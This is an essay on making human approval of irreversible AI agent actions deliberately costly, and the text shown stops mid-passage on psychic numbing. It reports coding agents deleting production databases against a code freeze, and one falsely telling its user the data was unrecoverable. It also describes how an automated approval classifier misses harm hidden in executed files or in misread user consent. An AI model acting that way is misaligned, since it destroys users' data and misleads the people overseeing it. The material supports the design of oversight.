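# Making approval of irreversible AI actions deliberately costly

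## What an approval step does and what friction adds to it

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as editing files, sending email, making payments and changing databases. Some of these actions are hard to undo, so developers often add an approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a person, called the approver, approves or rejects it.

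Approval can take a single keystroke. Friction is effort, time, coordination or discomfort that a designer deliberately adds to approval, for example by requiring a typed confirmation, a second signature or a day's wait. The argument for friction is that no one can correct a mistaken approval once an irreversible action has been taken. But many proposals are sound, and delaying a sound action also does harm.

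### From proposal to execution

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's customer software proposes to delete a table of old records from the live database. The approval step first checks the proposal against a set of rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes this step as a series of filters. Deny rules block some actions unconditionally, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. Designers write these rules according to how reversible an action is and how much damage a mistake would do. The proposed deletion ought to go to a person.

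What the approver sees matters because approving a goal such as "clean up the database" would leave the agent to choose the targets while it runs. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a scheme for programmers in which the agent first prepares an exact "intent" for the approver to accept, without changing anything. For a deletion, the intent might list the table, the number of rows, the time, and any condition that must hold first, such as the existence of a backup. The software then ties the approval to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the intent's contents, so that any later change to the intent voids the approval. In the slides' example, an approval also expires after 15 minutes and works only once.

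Immediately before execution, the system checks that the current state still matches what the approver saw. If someone has added rows to the table since, it stops and prepares a new request. Otherwise the deletion runs, and the system writes a receipt recording who approved what and which effects followed. It checks the receipt against the database because the agent's own report is not evidence. If no approver is available, the action waits.

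Friction acts on one link in this chain, the moment of decision. It does nothing about an action that never reaches the gate.

### The July 2025 database deletion

A well-known case shows how much that limit matters. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and by SaaStr's account had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live production database, which held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

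Lemkin then read the agent's false claim that the database could not be recovered because every version was gone. On July 19, he posted that the rollback had worked after all, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Two months earlier, Soto (2025) had explained in *Replit App History* that Neon, Replit's database supplier, made such rollbacks possible by recording all changes to an app's data and typically keeping up to seven days of history. The Stack pointed out that Replit's beginner documentation also stated that a rollback covers database changes and discards everything done after the chosen checkpoint.

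So the data was recoverable, although the incident caused some alarm and any work done since the checkpoint was lost. If the owner had believed the agent's report until the checkpoint history expired, they could no longer have restored the data.

The agent did not need approval to change the data. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent had working credentials for the live database. A slower or more solemn confirmation screen would have made no difference, because nobody asked Lemkin to confirm anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced different remedies, which Fortune (2025) listed as automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent cannot change the code.

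### Degrees of irreversibility

The SaaStr deletion turned out to be repairable, although it was described as catastrophic at the time, including in the agent's own output. It helps to distinguish four degrees of reversibility.

An action is easily reversible when someone can put everything back exactly as it was with little effort. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: there is a complete record of the earlier state, someone has the authority to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. An edit to a private file with a saved copy meets all three conditions, while a log of what happened may meet only the first.

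Other actions are hard to repair. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which handles reservations for car rental firms. The service was down for 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), though PC Gamer reported that the data was recovered after the company's infrastructure provider stepped in. An agent similarly deleted the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, after the owner upgraded to a faster support plan, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. In both cases recovery depended on outsiders who might have been unable to help.

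Some actions cannot be undone. Disclosure is a clear example, because a company can delete a public message but the people who read it still know what it said. Catastrophic actions, such as launching a nuclear weapon, also do more harm than any later effort could repair.

Catastrophe also depends on the size of the harm, which Waghmare and Sufi rightly treat separately from reversibility. A misspelled email to a client can't be recalled but hardly matters, while a database outage can ruin a week's trade even if the database fully recovers. An action is irreversible, in the sense that matters for approval, if no one can undo its effects, or if undoing them would cost nearly as much as the harm itself. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course partway through a task, uses nearly the same definition and counts an action as irreversible when the cost of compensating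 for it is prohibitive.

How reversible an action is also depends on circumstances that its name does not reveal. Replit now keeps a continuous history of production databases for seven days by default, but customers can shorten that to six hours or switch it off, so whether a deletion can be repaired depends on their settings and how much time has passed. Restoring an old copy can also destroy data, because it erases any records that colleagues have added since the agent's mistake.

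### Four kinds of friction

Software designers have long treated friction as a defect. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) links this to the standard advice of behavioural science to "make it easy", and argues that some obstacles help the people who meet them. Its example of too much ease is Amazon's one-click purchase, which removes a point at which a shopper might have reconsidered. The paper sorts positive friction by whether it restrains or prompts action, and by whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up other possibilities. Two of the resulting types apply directly to approval. One restrains an impulse, for instance with a waiting period or a layer of oversight. The other interrupts automatic behaviour, for instance with a dialog box that prompts the user to think before closing a program. An approver who is rushing to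 say yes may therefore need a different obstacle from one who has stopped reading.

At an approval gate the added cost can take four forms:

- **Felt moral weight.** The gate makes the approver feel responsible for the people the action will affect, for instance by showing who they are.
- **Effort.** The approver has to do something before the yes counts, such as write a reason or work out an answer before seeing the agent's. Replit asks anyone restoring a backup to type the word "restore".
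- **More people.** The action needs approval from two or more people, a rule known as multi-party sign-off.
- **Time.** A cooling-off period delays the decision itself, or delays execution after approval so that someone can still cancel.

Felt moral weight is moral friction. Effort, people and time are procedural friction because they impose a task or a wait regardless of what the approver feels. Either kind can occur without the other. Someone can type the name of a database without thinking about the customers whose data it holds. An approver who feels the gravity of a request can still miss the error, because it is possible to feel responsible without knowing which table the agent has selected. A single measure may add both kinds of friction. Writing a justification takes effort, and signing it may make the approver feel responsible for the decision.

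Moral friction also has a defence that does not depend on preventing mistakes. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a person facing a life sentence, or the refusal of life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what is at stake for them, even if an AI system would have decided identically. Faisal Hoque's *The cost of hollowing out human accountability* makes a similar argument about life-and-death decisions, and accepts that human decisions may be slower and less accurate. Because this is a claim about respect, no error rate could refute it, but it also gives no reason to expect fewer errors. Susienka has in mind judges, doctors and citizens, whose roles carry duties to particular people, so the argument applies far more readily to an agent that proposes to deny a patient coverage than to one that proposes to drop a database table.

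### Discrimination and approval threshold

Friction can help prevent harm in two ways. It can improve discrimination, which is how well an approver tells harmful requests from sound ones, or it can raise the approval threshold, which is how convinced an approver must be before saying yes, whatever the request. This distinction comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to human oversight of AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the two quantities as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer, and where the overseer draws the line between them.

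Take 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 990 are sound. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Approver | Harmful requests approved | Sound requests approved | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approval | 8 of 10 | 970 of 990 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Better discrimination | 4 of 10 | 970 of 990 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Mostly a higher threshold | 4 of 10 | 700 of 990 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

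Both changes halve the number of harmful approvals. Better discrimination does this without rejecting any more sound requests, but with the higher threshold the approver rejects another 270 sound requests to stop four more harmful ones, or about 68 for each harmful request stopped.

The last two columns use the standard formulas, which Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, apply to decisions that people make with AI help:

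d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

At an approval gate, H is the share of harmful requests that the approver rejects and F the share of sound requests that the approver rejects. Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the quick approver H is 0.20 and F is about 0.02, which gives Z values of −0.84 and −2.05 and a d′ of 1.2. A lower c means that the approver rejects on weaker evidence of a problem, and so has a higher approval threshold. (It falls somewhat in the middle row as well, although the approver there rejects no more sound requests than before. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the two groups of requests, and that midpoint moves when the groups separate.)

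The bottom row mostly, but not entirely, reflects a higher threshold. By the formulas, an approver who kept the original d′ of 1.2 and only became stricter could have stopped the same six harmful requests while still approving about 822 sound ones. This approver approved 700, so they also became worse at telling the two apart, as might happen to a person who is tired or rattled.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of an approver, because someone who approves everything is right 990 times in 1,000 and the quick approver only 972 times. A falling approval rate is no better, since an approver can achieve one by refusing at random. Any test of friction has to count both the harmful requests stopped and the sound requests lost. With only ten harmful requests in a thousand, the count of harmful requests stopped will be unreliable unless the test is large. Whether a higher threshold is worthwhile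 depends on the harm it prevents. Delaying 68 requests may be reasonable to prevent one irreversible disaster and absurd to prevent a misfiled document.

### Three positions on costly approval

Some argue that approval should stay fast. Their best argument is that speed is safe wherever undoing is easy, and that developers would do more good by improving recovery than by making approval harder. Soto makes this case for saved checkpoints, arguing that people can experiment freely with an agent when one click restores both the code and the data. Supporters can add that heavy prompts on routine work add to approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny that follows many similar requests. The position depends on how well an action can be undone, so it has little to offer where an action discloses a secret.

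A second group would add friction to approval for a few actions and leave the rest alone. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that agents pause at specific moments when proceeding would be dangerous, and it explicitly rejects a general slowdown. One trigger for a pause is a binding commitment or high-impact change that the user has not clearly approved. The paper calls for written policy to define "high impact" so that the model does not have to guess it from the wording of a request. In the UT Austin slides, reading a file needs no approval, but deleting data or replacing a master key requires two people or a logged emergency procedure. These proposals assume that someone can identify the dangerous actions in advance, and that the added friction makes approvers more discerning about them, when it may only make them more reluctant to approve.

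The third position is that approving individual actions may not work once agents act at volume. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. Reviewing each one would defeat the purpose of delegating. They propose that people set rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation before the agent starts, then inspect the logs and revise. Technical limits can support this approach. Huang and Zhou describe nested containment, in which isolated file systems, network restrictions and spending caps limit the damage any single action can do, whoever approved it. Replit's separation of databases after the SaaStr deletion is a limit of this kind, and it would have prevented that loss, which no confirmation screen could have done. The weakness is that people have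 to foresee what the rules should cover, state it correctly, and have an agent that complies. Baum and colleagues accept that such failures happen, and they offer limits set in advance as a complement to human intervention. A person still has to make a decision when an escalation condition is met, though less often than if they reviewed every action.

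## How people approve when approval is quick and frequent

The quick approver in the invented example above caught two harmful requests in ten. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a test in which real people in a similar position caught fewer. They were using Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code stops and shows a permission prompt before it runs a command or changes a file. This prompt is a small approval gate, and a programmer may see it dozens or hundreds of times a day.

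### The August 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the command could not run.

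Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic also put the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
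| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little even as a second check behind auto mode, because they caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands it let through.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is what we would expect from approval fatigue. But Anthropic does not say whether the organisers chose the moment of the swap at random, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

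Fatigue within a session cannot explain most of the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking, which can affect the first request as much as the fiftieth. Testers may also have brought a habit of clicking through prompts from their own work, or reasoned that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting. The cause matters for the design of an approval gate, because fewer prompts would relieve fatigue but might not affect the other causes.

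The fall from 17% to 5% in the share of dangerous prompts caught could mean that testers became worse at telling dangerous prompts from harmless ones, or that they became more willing to approve prompts in general. Anthropic does not report how many harmless prompts the testers rejected, which would help distinguish these explanations, but its figures for ordinary users allow a rough guess. Those users reject 3% of permission prompts, nearly all of which are presumably harmless. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate throughout, their d′, a measure on which 0 means no ability to tell the two kinds apart, fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts without reading them would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, and testers late in a session caught only 5%. But if the testers also rejected fewer harmless prompts as they tired, part of the fall reflects a greater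 willingness to approve.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the August article. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reported 93%. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether someone reviews requests carefully. If 990 of every 1,000 requests are sound, as in the earlier example, a flawless approver would approve 99% of them, so someone who approves 97% might be reading carefully or refusing at random.

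To support its reading, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This shows that users are quite willing to refuse the agent something. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without necessarily having spotted a danger. The gap could mean that people read plans and ignore commands, or that plans are often unsatisfactory and commands are nearly always fine. The swapped prompt is much better evidence because the organisers knew the right answer.

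The company also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

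This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show rates in ordinary use, and they would shift if the flagging system picked up milder cases in one mode than in the other. Users also choose their own mode, and those who work on live systems may keep manual approval on because the work is dangerous. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm however well people reviewed them. Anthropic doesn't report checking the model's grades against human judgement. It also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing that auto mode would become the default in its own product.

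### An experiment in which people caught more

A preregistered experiment from the same month found people much more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed the decisions of 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and banking. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as trying to buy a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

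One group of 34 people decided on every action, taking roughly eight seconds each time. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions (40.3%) and 94.1% of the necessary ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.8, which means they could tell the two apart fairly well.

Yan's main question was whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. They then approved 66.8% of the prompts for overreaching actions. Fifty-six of these prompts were for actions that the same participant had said, before the session, an assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

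Yan points out that this approval rate is not strictly comparable with the first group's, because people in the rules group saw prompts only for the categories they had marked "ask". But overall, the rules group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on every action.

For the remaining 44 participants, a model screened the actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants approved 46.1% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who had to decide on every action. In this experiment, removing most of the harmless requests did not make people better at refusing overreach.

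Yan's participants approved 40% of the bad requests, while Anthropic's testers approved 86%. Session length explains at most part of the difference, since testers early in their sessions still approved about 83%. The proportion of bad requests probably matters more. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to keep reading, whereas a coding tester saw one dangerous command among otherwise routine prompts.

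Yan's prompts were also easier to judge. They described each action in plain language and gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved, while a shell command can be hard to interpret even for a programmer. Yan's participants had just answered questions about what an assistant should be allowed to spend, send, delete and read, and supervising was their only task, while the testers also had code to write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on automation, which found that people monitor a system less closely when they are busy with other tasks.

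The overreaching requests in Yan's study were mostly mild, and some were arguably welcome, which would be expected to make people there more likely to approve than the testers were. Thirty of the 34 people who decided on everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few would count as a failure of oversight. They approved 32% of the other overreaching requests. So they refused about two thirds of these fairly debatable requests, while the testers refused about one in seven clearly dangerous ones.

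Neither experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's set-up is the closer match for a coding agent, because harm is rare, the prompts are technical and the approver is trying to get something else done. Yan's result is more relevant to a consumer assistant that asks a few questions that are easy to understand. Nobody in either study stood to lose real money or data.

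### Practitioners' accounts of their own approvals

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

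One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another felt that prompts defeat the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third said they read nothing when they had three hours to deliver a piece of work. Repetition, impatience and deadlines all lead people to click approve, and Salerno and colleagues conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants in future. This warning applies to any system that learns its permission rules from past approvals, because the user may have been tired when they gave them.

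In the same survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than others. This is not reassuring, because the swapped prompt was a clearly dangerous command, the kind of request people say they check most closely.

The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggests that being careful in general does little to stop developers from approving agent actions without close review. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 64% said they often did so for at least one of seven types of action. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Code review does not cover the same risks, since a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

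Developers who knew about the dangers did not report closer review either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, since developers who delegate more may simply hear about more incidents. But the finding gives little support to the idea that warning people about risk is enough. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven action types.

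Surveyed developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, but it may also be that careful people read both diffs and approval prompts.

### Turning the prompts off

Many users no longer see most of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Such rules can be narrow and sensible, but 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python.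 Allowing an interpreter is nearly as permissive as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

Users of other tools do this too. OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python". The company attributes uninformed approval to fatigue, lack of expertise or both.

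Users can bypass approval prompts and still supervise the agent. New Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to the news site The Decoder. Wu, Wermke and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some of them may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise file edits, but it doesn't help with an action that finishes before anyone can react, such as the wiping of PocketOS's database, which took an agent nine seconds.

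Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without prompts.) User review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge by; some reports involved both. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was partly or wholly unrecoverable.

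People tend to post only when something goes wrong, so these reports cannot show how often bypassing leads to harm. They do show two ways approval can fail. In the 80 cases, a harder approval step would have helped only if the user had left it on, and users turn prompts off because there are so many of them. In the 31 cases, the user might have read every word and still approved. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets whatever code is in the file run. Making someone type a reason before approving that command would add effort without telling them what it does.

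### Replacing the approver with an automated check

Some conclude that people should not be approving individual actions at all. The August figures strongly support this. Auto mode caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, was not subject to fatigue, and missed almost nothing that people caught. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it also rarely got in the way, blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. If approvers are clicking through prompts anyway, removing the prompts loses very little and spares them the interruptions. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several plans from August 14, 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

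The programmer Simon Willison found most of this persuasive. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), a blog post named after Anthropic's article, he agreed that constant prompts do not produce safe behaviour. But he also pointed to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed and asked for more independent confirmation. One of his worries was a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an innocent-looking setup command.

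Independent tests have since confirmed that worry. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not tool results, which are withheld to keep hostile text from influencing it. It therefore has trouble recognizing a harmful command when the harmful code is in a file that the command runs. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks of this kind, in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks still ended in harm. The researchers used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier, so the figure does not measure the product as Anthropic ships it.

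The same paper tests its own remedy, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, shows an AI approver what changed, and cancels the command if the approver objects. With Caper, harm fell to 7.8%. The approver blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to harmful ones when it couldn't see the changes, but only 1.0% when it could. A stricter approver working from the command text could not have told the two apart this well. A person shown only the text of a command has the same problem.

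Auto mode can also be wrong about what the user has agreed to. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented, for instance by treating a request to "clean up" some proposed changes as permission to overwrite their history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with requests that left the target or scale of an action vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the overreaching actions. More than a third of all actions that changed anything were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. The researchers chose ambiguous cases on purpose, so the 81% rate is a poor guide to everyday use, and Anthropic has strengthened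 the classifier since that April test.

The automated check is very good at catching commands that look dangerous, but much less reliable when the danger comes from a hidden script or from what the user meant. A person may know which database is live and what they meant by "clean up", which is a reason to keep people involved in some decisions. The August experiment could not test that advantage, because its testers had no projects of their own at stake and the command was obviously dangerous. It also didn't test careful human review, because it compared auto mode with people clicking through prompts. Anthropic describes auto mode's aim as matching or beating an average user who does that.

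The company's earlier post said that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and the August article still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets out a similar principle, under which everyday low-risk actions run without friction and higher-risk ones stop for review, though that review may be automated.

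Both policies would reduce the number of approvals people have to give, leaving more attention for each. But Yan's screened group also had fewer approvals to give and still let through nearly half of the overreach. Anthropic's recommendation includes no guidance on how to review a high-stakes change, and a user who follows it by switching back to manual mode gets the same kind of prompt that the testers approved six times out of seven.

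## Making the approver feel the moral weight of the action

The prompt that Anthropic's testers kept approving showed them a command and asked for a keystroke. Nothing in it reminded them of the people whose data a dangerous command could destroy. Designers who add moral friction hope approvers will take more care if they feel responsible for those people. The best-known proposal of this kind concerns nuclear weapons. It is far more extreme than anything a software company would build, but the objections to it also apply to milder versions.

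### Roger Fisher's proposal

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, published "Preventing Nuclear War" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He worried that a decision to launch could sound so abstract. A president might announce in a staff meeting, "On SIOP Plan One, the decision is affirmative", without anyone mentioning the dead. SIOP was the acronym for the American nuclear war plan.

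An officer followed the president with the launch codes in a black case. Fisher suggested instead putting the codes in a small capsule implanted next to the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a butcher knife. To launch, the president would first have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Inverse's *How to Stop Nuclear War With a Butcher Knife and Human Sacrifice* (2017) reprints the passage, in which Fisher has the president say, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die."

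Fisher's friends in the Pentagon thought this was terrible. They told him that having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that he "might never push the button."

Both sides expected the killing to make the president less ready to launch, but they disagreed about when his judgment would be sound. The Pentagon officials took his judgment in the staff meeting as the standard and thought the killing would interfere with it. Fisher thought the jargon of the staff meeting had already distorted the decision and that the killing would correct it. Evidence that a president would hesitate cannot settle this disagreement, because both sides predicted he would.

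### Cost and information

The killing would do two separate things. It would make approval more painful, and it might make the president more aware of what a launch involves. A simple rule helps to separate them. Suppose an approver says yes whenever

B − wH > k

B is the benefit the approver expects from the action, and H is the harm it will do. The weight w is how much of that harm the approver takes into account, with 1 meaning all of it, and k is the personal burden of saying yes. Abstract language might push w well below 1. The figures below are invented.

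| Request | Benefit (B) | Harm (H) | Balance with harm at full weight | Balance with harm at one-fifth weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Harmful | 15 | 20 | −5 | 11 |

An approver who gives harm a fifth of its proper weight will approve both the sound request and the harmful one, and will prefer the harmful one. Adding a personal cost of 10 makes the outcome worse, because it blocks only the sound request. A cost of 12 blocks both. No fixed cost can block only the harmful request, but an approver who gives harm its full weight will do so without any added cost.

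Fisher's volunteer would die whether the launch was right or wrong, so his death can only raise the president's threshold for approving a launch. It would help the president distinguish right launches from wrong ones only if the jargon had hidden something relevant that the killing made him see. The killing might well remind him that the plan kills people, but it could not help him judge whether the missiles on a radar screen were real, or whether a particular strike would kill thousands or millions.

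An approver can also give harm too much weight. In the example, an approver who gave it more than five times its proper weight would reject the sound request as well. This is one way to understand the Pentagon's objection, which is serious if the threat of retaliation is what keeps an enemy from attacking. But the objection only justifies using a gentler reminder than a killing, and it doesn't justify keeping the jargon.

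Inverse describes a less bloody variant, suggested in 1986 by the Nobel laureate physicist Owen Chamberlain, in which relatives of the most powerful Americans would live in Soviet cities and relatives of Soviet leaders in American ones. Unlike the volunteer's death, the harm to relatives would depend on what the leader attacked. Leaders would also have a private reason to spare the cities where their families lived, however strong the case for attacking them.

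A forced killing could even make the next step easier. In a 2012 experiment by Martens and Kosloff, people who believed they were killing bugs killed more of them as they went on. This is weak evidence about how a president would respond to killing a person, but it is a reason not to assume that a first hard act makes people more reluctant to commit a second.

### Distance from the person harmed

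Fisher assumed that people find it harder to harm someone they can see. The classic evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told a volunteer, called the teacher, to give stronger and stronger electric shocks to a learner, who was an actor receiving no real shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 teachers in all, and compared how many in each went on to the maximum of 450 volts.

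| Situation | Teachers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, not crying out | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Learner in another room, crying out | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Someone else gives the shocks while the teacher reads the questions | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

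Physical closeness made a large difference, while the learner's cries from another room changed the decision of about one person in 40. After Haslam and colleagues adjusted for the other differences between versions, teachers still obeyed less if the learner was closer, if they knew him, and if they gave the shocks themselves. Hearing at the start that the learner had heart trouble made no detectable difference, although he also complained about his heart in the standard script. This suggests a prompt that only tells the approver who might get hurt may have little effect.

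The experimenter's orders mattered at least as much as the learner's distance. When teachers could choose the level of shock, only one of 40 gave the maximum. An AI agent's proposal usually puts much less pressure on a person than a scientist's order does, so an approver may be freer to act on sympathy than Milgram's teachers were. But approvers may feel less sympathy, since they rarely see or hear the people the action would affect.

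The numbers are worth treating with some caution because each version had only 20 or 40 teachers, recordings show that the experimenter often pressed them harder than the published script allowed, and many participants doubted that the set-up was real. The results suggest that closeness makes people more likely to refuse a cruel order. But nobody had a good reason to give a 450-volt shock, so the results cannot show whether closeness also makes people refuse orders they ought to follow.

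Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes a more recent experiment that tested distance on its own. The psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues showed 317 students a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs. Each student received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill them all. (No ladybugs actually died.) Some students sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from elsewhere over a video link.

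The students in the same room as the machine killed fewer than those using the video link. Among the remote students, it made no significant difference whether they thought the machine was nearby or across the country. Rutchick and colleagues concluded that psychological remoteness matters more than physical distance. The remote students killed more even though they could see and hear the machine working, which is far more than an approval prompt conveys. A photograph or video of the people affected may therefore achieve much less than their presence would.

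Showing a face can still have some effect. Nautilus reports three experiments with the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another. The players had pictures of each other in two experiments and were on a video call in the third. Players whose partner's face was blurred kept more of the money. This is closer to what software can do, but the players were dividing money with a single visible partner, and many AI actions affect thousands of people, too many to show at once.

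### Large numbers and vivid descriptions

People's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of people harmed, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. If this affects approvers when an action could harm thousands, an accurate count of the people affected may do little to help them tell a serious harm from a catastrophic one.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic et al., 2026) tested this with 2,957 American adults. Participants read a mock news article about a war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, though some of its soldiers would die. They then chose between continuing the ground war and ending it with a nuclear strike on a city. Some participants were told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others were told 2 million.

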